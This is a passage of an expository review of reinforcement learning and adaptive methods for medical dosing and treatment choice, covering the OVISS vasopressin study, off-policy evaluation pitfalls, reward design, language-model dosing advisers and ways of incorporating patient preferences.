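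More flexible curves can help. Lee compared three simple formulas with two methods that require only that average toxicity never falls as the dose rises. The trials had up to 45 patients and measured toxicity on a continuous scale instead of as a yes or no. On four of seven true curves, all of them nonlinear, the flexible methods had the smallest average error in the recommended dose. BOIN makes no assumption about the curve's shape during the trial, but this means it uses mainly the results at the current dose.

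### Use in real trials

Wheeler and colleagues cite two reviews of phase I trials. In the first, 20 of 1,235 trials published between 1991 and 2006 (1.6%) used a model-based design. In the second, 92 of 1,712 trials published between 2008 and 2014 (5.4%) did, and 59 of those 92 used the continual reassessment method. Li and colleagues report that about 10% of phase I cancer trials used model-based designs by 2020 to 2022. BOIN has spread faster in industry, and it has the practical advantage that a clinician can check each decision against a printed table.

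Wheeler and colleagues attribute the slow uptake to a lack of expertise and easy-to-use software, and to a fear that clinicians cannot overrule a model. But clinicians can overrule one, as the leukaemia investigators did when they refused to jump from 0.5 to 6 mg. The limited evidence from completed trials also favours models. *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* cites a review in which 11 model-based trials were shorter, needed fewer patients and had a lower percentage of toxicities than 161 rule-based ones. With so few model-based trials, and different drugs being tested, the review cannot establish that the designs caused the difference.

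Li and colleagues do not include bandits in their list of dose-escalation methods, even in the category for rare designs. The evidence described here for bandits in dose finding comes from simulations, in which the researchers chose the toxicity rates, the observation window and the definition of a correct dose. Versions of Thompson's idea have a longer history in randomisation between rival treatments, where no participant risks receiving an untested high dose because a random draw made it look promising.

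## Adjusting one patient's treatment over time

A patient in intensive care has new results every hour, and reinforcement learning can use them to choose each next step in her treatment. Most medical systems of this kind learn offline, from records of past care, which makes it hard to tell whether a new treatment policy would help patients.

### How Q-learning works

Most of these systems treat care as a *Markov decision process*, which assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Hospital records rarely satisfy this assumption. A record may include a patient's noon blood pressure but not that she told her family the day before she wanted no more machines.

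*Q-learning* estimates a number, Q, for each combination of state and action: the total discounted reward to expect from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. In the earlier invented example of a cancer tablet, the middle dose earned 4 points a month, while the high dose earned 5 but made the patient so ill that the next month earned 0. Suppose she is well again after that month and treatment continues indefinitely, with the same discount factor of 0.9.

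Staying on the middle dose for good is worth 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + …, which adds up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40. Taking the high dose once and then returning to the middle dose is worth 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 40 = 37.4. The algorithm does not know these totals at the start. It approaches them by correcting its estimates after each observed month:

new Q = old Q + *α* × (reward + *γ* × best Q in the next state − old Q).

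Here *γ* is the discount factor and *α* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. Suppose the current estimate for the high dose is 39. A patient takes it, earns 5 points and becomes ill, a state worth 36. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value based on that month is 5 + 0.9 × 36 = 37.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate then falls from 39 to 38.84.

The discount factor, *γ*, represents a preference about time. In this example, the high dose is the better choice if *γ* is below 0.25. Developers normally choose the factor, but patients may differ considerably in how they weigh this month against next year.

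Ordinary Q-learning would have to give patients the high dose many times to learn that it is worse. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) says that most medical work is offline because such exploration is dangerous. A common offline version, fitted Q-iteration, breaks old records into steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. It fits a model of Q to all the steps, uses that model to recalculate the targets, and repeats.

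The weak point is the use of the best Q in the next state, because the action with the highest estimate may be one that clinicians never took in that state. If the model estimates that an untried dose is worth 50 when it is worth 20, no record can correct the estimate, and the policy will choose that dose because of the error. Newer methods lower the estimates for rarely recorded actions. Zhao points out that this does not address missing causes, because if the records omit why doctors chose a treatment, these methods omit it too.

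### Estimating how a new policy would have done

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates the results of one policy from data collected under another. The best-known method, importance sampling, gives each recorded patient a weight. For each decision, the analyst divides the probability that the new policy would have taken the recorded action by the probability that clinicians would have taken it. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios.

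Suppose 100 patients each had two visits. Clinicians chose a high dose 10% of the time and a low dose 90% of the time, and a new policy would do the reverse. With average luck, the records look like this:

| Recorded doses | Patients | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High at both visits | 1 | (0.9 ÷ 0.1)² = 81 | 81% |
| High at one visit | 18 | 1 | 18% |
| Low at both visits | 81 | (0.1 ÷ 0.9)² = 0.012 | 1% |

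One patient carries 81% of the weight. If 60% of the others survived, the estimated survival under the new policy is 92% if she survived and 11% if she died. Analysts measure this problem with the *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 100² ÷ 6,579, or about 1.5 patients.

Longer sequences make the weights more variable because each further decision is another chance for the new policy to depart from the recorded care, as *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) explains. If clinicians do what a fixed rule recommends half of the time, about 31 of 1,000 patients will match it through five decisions, and about one will match it through ten.

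A second method, fitted Q evaluation, learns the Q values of the new policy from the records without reweighting patients. Its estimates are steadier but depend on the model being right. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) applied both methods to drugs that prevent clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. For importance sampling, the effective sample size was 0.21%, equivalent to about 270 patients in a registry of that size. Fitted Q evaluation favoured the learned policy (*p* = 0.048), and adding a reward for an intermediate outcome lowered the *p* value to 0.0002. The paper warns that a reader following standard practice could take this for strong evidence of improvement, when it may come from confounding built into the reward. When the researchers compared five families of algorithm under the same reward, none showed an improvement.

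### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

In septic shock, an infection makes blood pressure fall so far that organs begin to fail. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if pressure stays low, but offer little detail on when to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to look for a better rule.

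The researchers used records of 14,453 patients from 232 US hospitals. The algorithm learned from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, and the researchers tested the rule it learned on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere. They divided the first 120 hours of shock into hourly steps. At each step the algorithm decided only whether to start vasopressin, not what dose to give or when to stop.

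Kalimouttou and colleagues built the reward from death and four measurements. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical summary of the study for intensive care doctors, lists the points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Organ failure score (SOFA) falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Blood lactate, a sign of poor circulation, falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Blood pressure recovers to 65 mm Hg within four hours | +1 |
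| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
| Death | −20 |

The Bottom Line calls these values seemingly arbitrary and gives an example. On survival points alone, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours scores 24, the same as one who dies there after 44 hours (44 − 20). With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the patient who dies scores higher, 22.8 against 21.4, because discounting shrinks a penalty that comes late.

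The learned rule used vasopressin far more than clinicians did.

| In the 10,217 patients from other hospitals | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 µg/kg/min | 0.20 µg/kg/min |
| Median organ failure score at the start | 9 | 7 |

Estimated by importance sampling, the rule's reward was 31 points higher than that of the clinicians' decisions (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the smaller Californian test group, the interval was −48 to 129, which does not rule out a large loss. The researchers also compared hours when care agreed with the rule to hours when it did not. After adjustment for measured differences, agreement was associated with 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91)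 and much lower odds of needing dialysis, but there was no difference in mechanical ventilation.

A few things that patients might care about are missing from the reward:

- how well survivors could think, move and look after themselves months later, which the records did not contain;
- harms of vasopressin such as lost blood flow to the fingers, unless they changed one of the listed measurements;
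- pain, confusion and time spent attached to machines;
- whether the patient wanted more life support at all.

### How well OVISS ruled out other explanations

Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an *E-value*, which shows how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the whole association. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, analysts first take the square root of the odds ratio, here 0.90, and invert it to get 1.11. The E-value is then

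1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46.

A hidden factor would therefore have to be linked to both death and agreement with the rule by a factor of at least 1.46. That is not very strong, and the data left out two factors that could each plausibly matter that much: the source of the infection and when surgeons dealt with it. The same formula gives only 1.27 for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, 0.91.

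The researchers also ran two tests that should have found no association. They checked whether agreement with the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, and whether following a crude rule of starting vasopressin two hours into shock predicted survival. Neither association was statistically significant, which is some reassurance against errors in the calculation. But how ill a patient is hardly affects whether she dies in an odd or an even hour, so the first test would probably miss bias from differences in how ill patients were, which is the bias that matters most.

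Changing the set-up weakened the results. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). At 0.95, the 20 points for a death on the fifth day count as only 0.04 points in the first hour, compared with 6 points at 0.99. Using two-hour steps or weighting the reward components equally also removed the statistical significance.

### Why agreement with a rule is not proof

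Suppose vasopressin has no effect on survival and a rule recommends it to everyone. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have decided against further life support. Doctors respect this and do not give them vasopressin, and 45 die. Doctors give the drug to half of the other 950, and 35% of each half die.

In this invented example, 35% of patients died in the group whose care agreed with the rule, and 40% died in the other group, which includes the 50 patients who declined. The odds ratio is 0.80, almost the same as in OVISS, even though the drug had no effect. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for severity of illness, but nobody can adjust for a decision that is missing from the data.

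According to *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), intensive care doctors frequently stop blood pressure drugs because a patient has moved to comfort care, but historical data don't label these cases differently from those in which the patient recovered. The paper cites studies in which the share of intensive care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%. Patients' values can therefore be missing from an algorithm's reward and still distort what it learns about a drug.

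Patients whose treatment agrees with a rule can also survive more often when that rule gives different advice from OVISS. At one hospital, doctors were supposed to start vasopressin only when norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, higher than the median dose at which the OVISS rule started it. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients there. In-hospital mortality was 31% when doctors followed the protocol and 53% when they did not. The study is small, and De Nadal warns against drawing a causal conclusion. Still, patients who receive well-organised care may do better and also be more likely to receive treatment that matches whatever protocol a researcher examines.

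The same problem affects VentPilot, a system that learned ventilator settings offline and took intensive care doctors' preferences into account. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that patients whose care resembled VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a group of 283 and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011. Nobody had assigned those patients to treatment guided by VentPilot.

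OVISS also contains little direct evidence about timing, its main subject. Among the 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the clinicians started vasopressin, the two start times fell in the same hour for only 338 (14%). A commentary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM, 2025) nonetheless described the study as outstanding and as further support for starting vasopressin early.

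A randomised trial has since tested that general idea. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that starting vasopressin earlier did not lower mortality or improve other outcomes. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, with 3,959 patients in 13 US hospitals. This finding considerably weakens the case for the OVISS rule, which would have given vasopressin to nearly nine patients in ten, usually within hours. A rule that found the right moment for each patient could still help.

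No trial yet appears to use the OVISS rule itself to guide care. The closest is CASPER-Pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, which MediFind's *Clinical Decision Support Assistance to Randomize Patients* lists as recruiting. Its software randomly assigns patients to early or standard vasopressin according to their norepinephrine dose. According to Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*, the investigators plan to enrol about 300 patients, mainly to test whether the software's alerts can produce two groups that start vasopressin at clearly different times.

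### How the reward changes the policy

In 2018, Gregory Yauney and Pratik Shah at MIT trained an algorithm to schedule chemotherapy for brain tumours. They trained it on 50 simulated patients and tested it on another 50. The reward went up when the average tumour diameter shrank, and one version of the reward subtracted a penalty for the amount of drug. Without the penalty, the algorithm produced schedules close to those of human experts. With the penalty, it cut most doses to a half or a quarter and skipped others, and the simulated tumours still shrank.

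MIT's news office presented the work as a way to improve patients' quality of life. Lower doses may well do that, but the reward was based only on tumour size and dose. The size of the dose penalty determined how far the doses fell, and the simulation could not show how large a penalty a patient would choose.

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, argue that survival alone is a poor training signal for an algorithm, although using it seems to avoid such choices. The outcome comes only once, after a long series of decisions, and a strong patient may survive bad treatment while a very sick one may die despite good treatment. They recommend rewarding the algorithm for improvements in the patient's condition during treatment and using survival to check that reward.

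Rewarding a good condition has its own trap. Suppose each hour earns the patient's health score, from 0 to 10. Holding her at 6 for five hours earns 30 points. Getting her from 6 to 9 in two hours and discharging her earns perhaps 7.5 + 9 = 16.5. An algorithm would learn to keep her in intensive care. Xu and colleagues describe this kind of loitering in policies trained on conventional rewards. Their system, medR, avoids it by rewarding the *change* in health, so that holding steady earns 0 and recovery earns 3. The reward for one step is

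*γ* × health afterwards − health before − *λ* × intensity of treatment.

The health score also counts for less as hours pass and when the measurements are old. A large language model chooses the measurements, clinicians check that choice, and the model writes the formula. The last term discourages heavy treatment, but *λ* is another exchange rate that somebody has to set.

Xu and colleagues trained policies for sepsis, ventilation and dialysis, and compared their scores by importance sampling. Higher is better.

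| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' own decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Changes in condition only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Both combined | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The policy rewarded only for survival performs worst among the learned policies for sepsis and ventilation. For dialysis, the differences between policies are far smaller than the uncertainty. Another language model wrote the reward used to compute these scores, so they show which policies do well by that reward, but not whether more patients would live. None of medR's three aims (a stable body, reliable data and little treatment) came from asking patients.

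Older sepsis studies found the same dependence on the reward. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, seven rewards produced policies with estimated mortality from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for clinicians, so a policy could appear better or worse than clinicians depending on the reward. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that learned policies also changed with the length of the time step, the measurements included and the random numbers used to start training. *Position* (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data and found that random treatment sometimes scored better than the learned policies.

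Zhao therefore wants studies to treat sensitivity to the reward as a main analysis and report it as prominently as the headline result. If a small change in the weights produces a very different policy, the study "has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner." By this standard, the OVISS result with equal weights should be reported alongside the odds ratio of 0.81. Zhao adds that learning rewards from people's preferences does not remove the value judgement, and that absolute clinical prohibitions should not be penalties, because an algorithm can accept a penalty when other rewards outweigh it.

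### Six stages of evidence

Zhao arranges the evidence for a medical policy as a ladder, where each stage depends on the ones below. OVISS has covered part of the ladder.

| Stage | Question | What OVISS offers |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the states, actions and reward fit the clinical problem? | Measurements familiar to doctors; disputed weights; no data on later function |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Adjustment for measured differences, an E-value of 1.46 and two tests for spurious results |
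| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Higher estimated reward; odds ratio of 0.81 |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Similar across hospitals, sexes, races and ages; not significant with equal weights or two-hour steps |
| Prospective study | Does it help when people use it? | None yet |
| Monitoring | Does it keep working after launch? | Not applicable yet |

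At the first stage, Zhao asks developers to document who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules are absolute. Few medical papers explain the first two as clearly as they describe their algorithms.

Prospective testing can start with a *silent trial*, in which the system makes recommendations that clinicians do not see and researchers compare them with what happened. The system can then give clinicians limited advice before moving to a controlled trial. Each step adds information that old records cannot supply. Doctors may ignore the advice, follow it too readily or respond late, so the treatment being tested is the combination of doctor and software. Zhao advises deciding beforehand when clinicians can override a recommendation and how to analyse the cases in which they do.

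A good score at a lower stage can still rule out policies for which the records contain too little evidence and show which ideas are worth testing in a trial. But it is a mistake to describe a high estimated reward as an improvement in care.

### Systems tested on patients

Few of these systems have been used with patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes one that recommended insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Its developers trained it on hospital records and then tried it on 16 patients, whose average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The trial showed that doctors could use the system. It did not show that the system's doses were better than the doctors' own, because it had no control group and glucose often improves in hospital once staff begin to adjust treatment every day.

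Insulin dosing is one of the easier cases for this method. Glucose responds within hours, a meter measures it cheaply, and doctors broadly agree on the target range. But a reward based on glucose alone leaves out the number of injections, the finger pricks and a patient's fear of low blood sugar at night.

The pain trial, which John Piette and colleagues described in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (2022), had a stronger design. It randomised 278 patients with chronic back pain in the US veterans' health system to one of two forms of cognitive behavioural therapy. The comparison group was offered ten weekly 45-minute phone sessions with a therapist. In the other group, a reinforcement learning system used patients' reports from daily automated calls to choose each week between a 45-minute session, a 15-minute session and a recorded message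 from the therapist.

After three months, the adaptive group met the trial's criterion for doing "no worse" than the standard group. Disability scores differed by 0.72 points in favour of the adaptive therapy (95% confidence interval from 2.06 in its favour to 0.62 against). After six months, 37% of patients in the adaptive group had a meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% in the standard group. The adaptive therapy used less than half as much therapist time.

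This is much better evidence than an odds ratio from old records, because patients were randomly assigned to therapies. It also shows that a system can use patients' own reports as it makes decisions. But this system could safely learn from its mistakes, because the worst a bad recommendation could do was give a patient a shorter phone call than she needed. A mistake with vasopressin could lead to the loss of fingers or death. Success in allocating therapist time therefore provides little evidence about whether reinforcement learning can choose drug doses.

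### Language models as dosing advisers

A language model can recommend a dose without being trained for that task, because it has already been trained on medical text. In *Are Large Language Models Dynamic Treatment Planners?* (2025), Zhiyao Luo and Tingting Zhu tested this by having open models advise on insulin for simulated people with type 1 diabetes. With carefully written prompts, small models did about as well as reinforcement learning systems trained for the purpose, and sometimes better, especially for stable patients. But when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models tended to recommend too much insulin. Their mistakes included arithmetic errors, confusion about the order of events and inconsistent clinical logic.

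An arithmetic error can be dangerous even if the rest of the advice is sensible. Suppose a patient needs 1 unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate and eats 60 g, so the right dose is 6 units. If the model fails to count the 4 units she took an hour ago for the same meal, it recommends 6 more, and her blood sugar may fall dangerously low. Ordinary software can calculate the dose and enforce a maximum, which is a good reason to use it for both.

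Xu and colleagues used a language model in a different role, to judge recorded treatment. They gave a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, each patient's whole history, including whether the patient survived, and asked it to spread 15 points of credit or blame over the decisions. Knowing whether the patient survived seemed to influence how it judged the earlier decisions. The policies trained on its scores agreed with clinicians on dialysis doses for survivors 51% of the time, compared with 66% for medR. These results identify errors to test for, but they don't set a limit on what language models can do, because agreement with clinicians is a weak test of quality and much stronger models are now available.

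The more recent *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) combines a language model with offline reinforcement learning. The language model proposes treatments from a grid of 25 options, and a separately trained model of long-term value helps to select one. The researchers held out 500 patients for the final test and used fitted Q evaluation to estimate how the policies would have performed. Adding a language model does not remove the difficulties of offline reinforcement learning. If the records omit that a patient had declined further treatment, they still give a misleading picture of what the treatment achieved.

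Training can also teach a model the wrong habits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) studied models that gather information over several turns before choosing an action. Reinforcement learning improved some of them, left others unchanged and made others worse. A model could raise its average score by asking fewer questions or by choosing an aggressive action that worked in most cases. The paper recommends rewarding useful intermediate decisions as well as the final one. It also recommends checking before training that the model sometimes gathers evidence before it acts, since training cannot reinforce behaviour that never occurs.

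Asking fewer questions is a particular problem in dosing, because a conversation is one of the few places where a patient could mention that she plays the violin and dreads numb fingers. If the score depends only on whether the final dose matches a reference answer, asking about her hands doesn't raise the score, and training may eliminate the question.

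## Fitting treatment to the individual patient's preferences

To account for the preferences of a patient who plays the violin and dreads numb fingers, a dosing algorithm needs a number for how much avoiding numbness matters to her. Some researchers work out which treatment is best for each possible value of that number. Others estimate it from a questionnaire or try to learn it from clinicians' notes and past treatment decisions.

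### Leaving the weight open

Suppose treatment X scores 0.7 on symptom control and 0.4 on daily functioning, while treatment Y scores 0.5 and 0.7. If functioning has a weight of *w* and symptoms have a weight of 1 − *w*, the totals are

X: 0.7 × (1 − *w*) + 0.4 × *w* = 0.7 − 0.3*w*

Y: 0.5 × (1 − *w*) + 0.7 × *w* = 0.5 + 0.2*w*.

Both totals are 0.58 at *w* = 0.4. X is better for patients who give functioning less weight than that, and Y for those who give it more. Choosing between them doesn't require knowing the exact weight a patient gives functioning. If she is unsure whether hers is 0.6 or 0.9, Y is better either way.

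In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) extend this comparison to sequences of treatments. They report the range of weights for which each treatment is best, whereas the usual procedure is to ask for one weight and recommend one treatment. They object that asking for a weight takes time, is hard to do accurately and does not show the patient whether a slightly different weight would have changed the recommendation. Near the boundary between two ranges, the two treatments do about equally well, so the doctor and patient can decide on other grounds, such as cost or the dosing schedule.

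A weight of 0.4 means little to most patients. In the poster *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, the same researchers express the boundary as how many points on one outcome a patient would trade for a point on the other. Y gains 0.3 on functioning and loses 0.2 on symptoms, so it suits anyone who would give up at least two-thirds of a point of symptom control for one point of functioning.

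For a sequence of treatments, the calculation starts at the last decision. Plotted against *w*, each treatment's score is a straight line. The best score follows whichever line is highest, so it bends where the best treatment changes. The algorithm estimates the average of these bent lines over the states a patient might reach, adds the score for the previous stage and repeats. The number of bends could become enormous, but in tests with 1,290 patients, three treatments and three stages, there were about 3,000, and the calculation took under seven seconds.

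Lizotte and colleagues applied the method to CATIE, an 18-month US trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. These are the results for patients with mid-range symptoms.

| Patients | Best if only symptoms count | Best at intermediate weights | Best if only body weight counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting treatment | Olanzapine | One of these two | Ziprasidone |
| Switching because of side effects | Olanzapine | Risperidone | Ziprasidone |
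| Switching because the first drug failed | Clozapine | Clozapine, unless body weight matters a great deal | Olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine |

Adding quality of life as a third outcome changed little. Among patients switching drugs because of side effects, the best drug usually depended on how much body weight mattered to the patient and hardly at all on how much symptoms mattered relative to quality of life, probably because the two improve together.

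The analysis favours clozapine for most patients whose first drug failed, although Lizotte and colleagues describe it as a last resort and much more toxic than the alternatives. Weight gain was the only side effect they scored, so clozapine's other harms did not count against it directly, whatever preference weights were used.

The boundaries also depend on how the outcomes are scaled. Doubling the functioning scores of X and Y would move the boundary from 0.4 to 0.25, although neither treatment had changed. Lizotte and colleagues converted their outcomes to percentiles, so an equal weighting treats one percentile of symptoms as worth one percentile of body mass index. When they multiplied the body mass scores by 50, the ranges for two of the three recommended drugs shrank to very narrow intervals near zero. A patient who chose a weight of 0.5 on that scale would have little idea how much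 of one outcome she was trading for the other.

Weighted sums can also exclude a reasonable compromise. Treatment Z scores 0.56 on symptoms and 0.54 on functioning. No value of *w* gives it the highest weighted sum, yet a patient who mainly wants to avoid doing badly on either outcome would choose it over X and Y. Lizotte and colleagues use weighted sums because other formulas are harder to compute and interpret over several stages. Their analysis gives no margins of error and does not correct for missing data, so the boundaries look more exact than they are.

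### Estimating the weight from a questionnaire

Patients could in principle set the weights themselves. In a lecture, Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) call this infeasible without special training. They describe an alternative in which patients answer questions they can easily understand, and a statistical model estimates their preferences from the answers. In *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018) developed such a model for a single decision between two treatments, with two outcomes and yes-or-no questions.

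Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to several decisions, more than two treatments and questions with more than two answers. Their method, APP-RL, scores each stage of treatment as

Φ(*h*) × efficacy + (1 − Φ(*h*)) × safety,

where safety is the toxicity outcome scored so that higher is better. The patient's hidden preference, *h*, can be any number. The function Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts *h* into a weight between 0 and 1. Values of −1, 0 and 1 give efficacy a weight of 0.16, 0.50 and 0.84.

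The model assumes that *h* affects how a patient answers each question. For a yes-or-no question, the chance of a yes is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*α*₀ + *α*₁*h*))).

The coefficient *α*₁ measures how much the answer reveals. Here are two of the ten questions that Zhong and Wang simulated.

| | Yes if *h* = −1 | Yes if *h* = 0 | Yes if *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 7 (*α*₀ = 1.27, *α*₁ = 2.96) | 16% | 78% | 99% |
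| Question 6 (*α*₀ = 0.42, *α*₁ = 0.16) | 56% | 60% | 64% |

If the three values of *h* are equally likely at the start, the expected weight on efficacy is 0.50. A yes to question 7 raises it to 0.65, and a no lowers it to 0.24. A yes to question 6 raises it only to 0.51, so that question is not worth the patient's time.

APP-RL then works as follows:

1. It estimates the coefficients and every patient's preference together, from all the answers.
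2. For the last stage, it combines each patient's efficacy and safety results using her own weight.
3. It adjusts for the fact that doctors gave different treatments to different kinds of patients. The adjustment works if either the model of doctors' choices or the model of outcomes is right.
4. It grows a decision tree, which divides patients into groups and assigns each group the treatment with the highest expected score.
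5. It moves back one stage and repeats the process, crediting each earlier treatment with the results to expect if the best treatments follow.

The scores add up across stages, and patients can answer a new questionnaire at each one. For example, a patient gives efficacy a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2 at the first stage. Her results are 6 for efficacy and 3 for safety, so that stage scores 4.8 + 0.6 = 5.4. At the second stage her weights are 0.4 and 0.6 and her results are 5 and 8, which score 2.0 + 4.8 = 6.8 and bring her total to 12.2.

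Like most methods that learn from past care, APP-RL needs records of every treatment in every kind of patient, and it assumes that nothing unrecorded affected both treatment and outcome. It also assumes that once a patient's characteristics and her answers to the questions are known, her hidden preference has no further connection with the treatment she received or how well she would do on each option. This second assumption fails if a patient tells her doctor that she hates needles, the doctor prescribes tablets for that reason, and no question mentions needles.

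### What the questionnaire methods have shown

Zhong and Wang tested APP-RL only on simulated patients. With one decision between two treatments, it chose the right one for 87% of patients after learning from 300 people and for 97% after learning from 1,000. Butler and colleagues' method chose correctly for 71% and 77%. With two stages and three treatments at each, APP-RL chose correctly at both stages for 92% of patients when the true rule was a decision tree and 82% when it was not, compared with 11% by chance. The two-stage figures are for 1,000 patients and use the simpler of two ways of scoring wrong choices.

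The comparison with Butler and colleagues' method favours APP-RL because the true rule was a tree, the form APP-RL fits, while the older method used linear models. Zhong and Wang also generated the questionnaire answers from the same kind of model that APP-RL fits, so the test could not show whether a real questionnaire captures what people value.

A less obvious problem is that the recommendations may not be fully individual. In the one-stage simulations, the correct treatment depended only on a patient's characteristics, so two patients with the same characteristics had the same correct treatment even if their preferences were opposite. Preferences affect the scores used to build the decision tree, but the tree divides patients by their characteristics. Zhong and Wang note that it could use any recorded data. Someone choosing between X and Y needs a rule that recommends different treatments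 on either side of *w* = 0.4, so a system built this way should let the tree divide patients by their estimated preference weight.

*Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for several stages and several treatments that takes preferences into account, although Zhong and Wang write that they know of no earlier method that does this. The method estimates a weight for each outcome, and it can handle any number of outcomes. It multiplies the patient's expected weights by the results predicted for her on each treatment, so different answers can lead directly to different recommendations. It makes its own version of the assumption about hidden preferences, and it too has been tested in simulations.

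Zitovsky and colleagues also consider what to do when a patient's answers leave her preference weight uncertain. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she gives functioning a weight of 0.3 and a 40% chance that she gives it 0.8. Her expected weight is 0.5, which favours Y. But she would most probably choose X, which is better at 0.3. A cautious rule based on each treatment's worst case also favours Y, which would score at least 0.56, while X could score as little as 0.46. The same answers can therefore support either treatment, depending on whether the aim is the best average result, the most likely match or protection against a bad mismatch.

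The researchers designed their simulations around BEST, a US trial for chronic low back pain. Its preference questionnaire asks patients to make 12 choices between pairs of described outcomes and to rank the outcomes. Patients also rate their satisfaction with treatment from 1 to 7. An earlier version of the paper, *A Flexible Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Into Q-Learning*, explains why satisfaction alone is a poor target. If patients say they are satisfied whenever their result passes some threshold, an algorithm that maximises satisfaction will treat all results above it as equally good.

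According to UNC CSCC's *Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatment*, the trial had 1,014 participants at 12 centres from 2022 to 2024, so its data could provide a test on real patients. The trial itself has a narrower aim, which *Baseline characteristics of participants in the Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatments clinical trial* (2025) describes as reducing pain intensity and interference at 24 weeks.

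### Learning a reward from discharge summaries

Patients in intensive care are often too ill to fill in a questionnaire. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) instead used the summaries that clinicians already write at the end of a hospital stay. Their data covered 25,370 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

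A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5:

- 1: sudden or early death that better care might have prevented
- 2: death after a long or largely irreversible decline
- 3: survival with severe lasting problems, or close to death
- 4: partial recovery
- 5: good recovery

It also rated from 0 to 1 how much the summary revealed about sepsis treatment. The researchers then paired patients with different scores and treated the higher-scoring course as the preferred one. To turn these pairs into a reward, they used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into ratings. If *R*ᵢ is the total reward over one patient's course and *R*ⱼ the total over another's, the probability that the first is preferred is

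exp(*R*ᵢ) ÷ (exp(*R*ᵢ) + exp(*R*ⱼ)).

Reward totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the reward for each four-hour step until better-scored courses tend to have higher totals. Pairs count for more if their scores are further apart and both summaries are informative. A pair scored 5 and 2, with relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16. With scores of 5 and 4 and the same ratings, the weight would be 0.72.

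Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries with the same scale. The language model gave the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians gave the same score 74% of the time. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises larger differences more heavily and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.910 between the model and clinicians and 0.917 between clinicians. The model therefore applied the scale about as consistently as the clinicians did.

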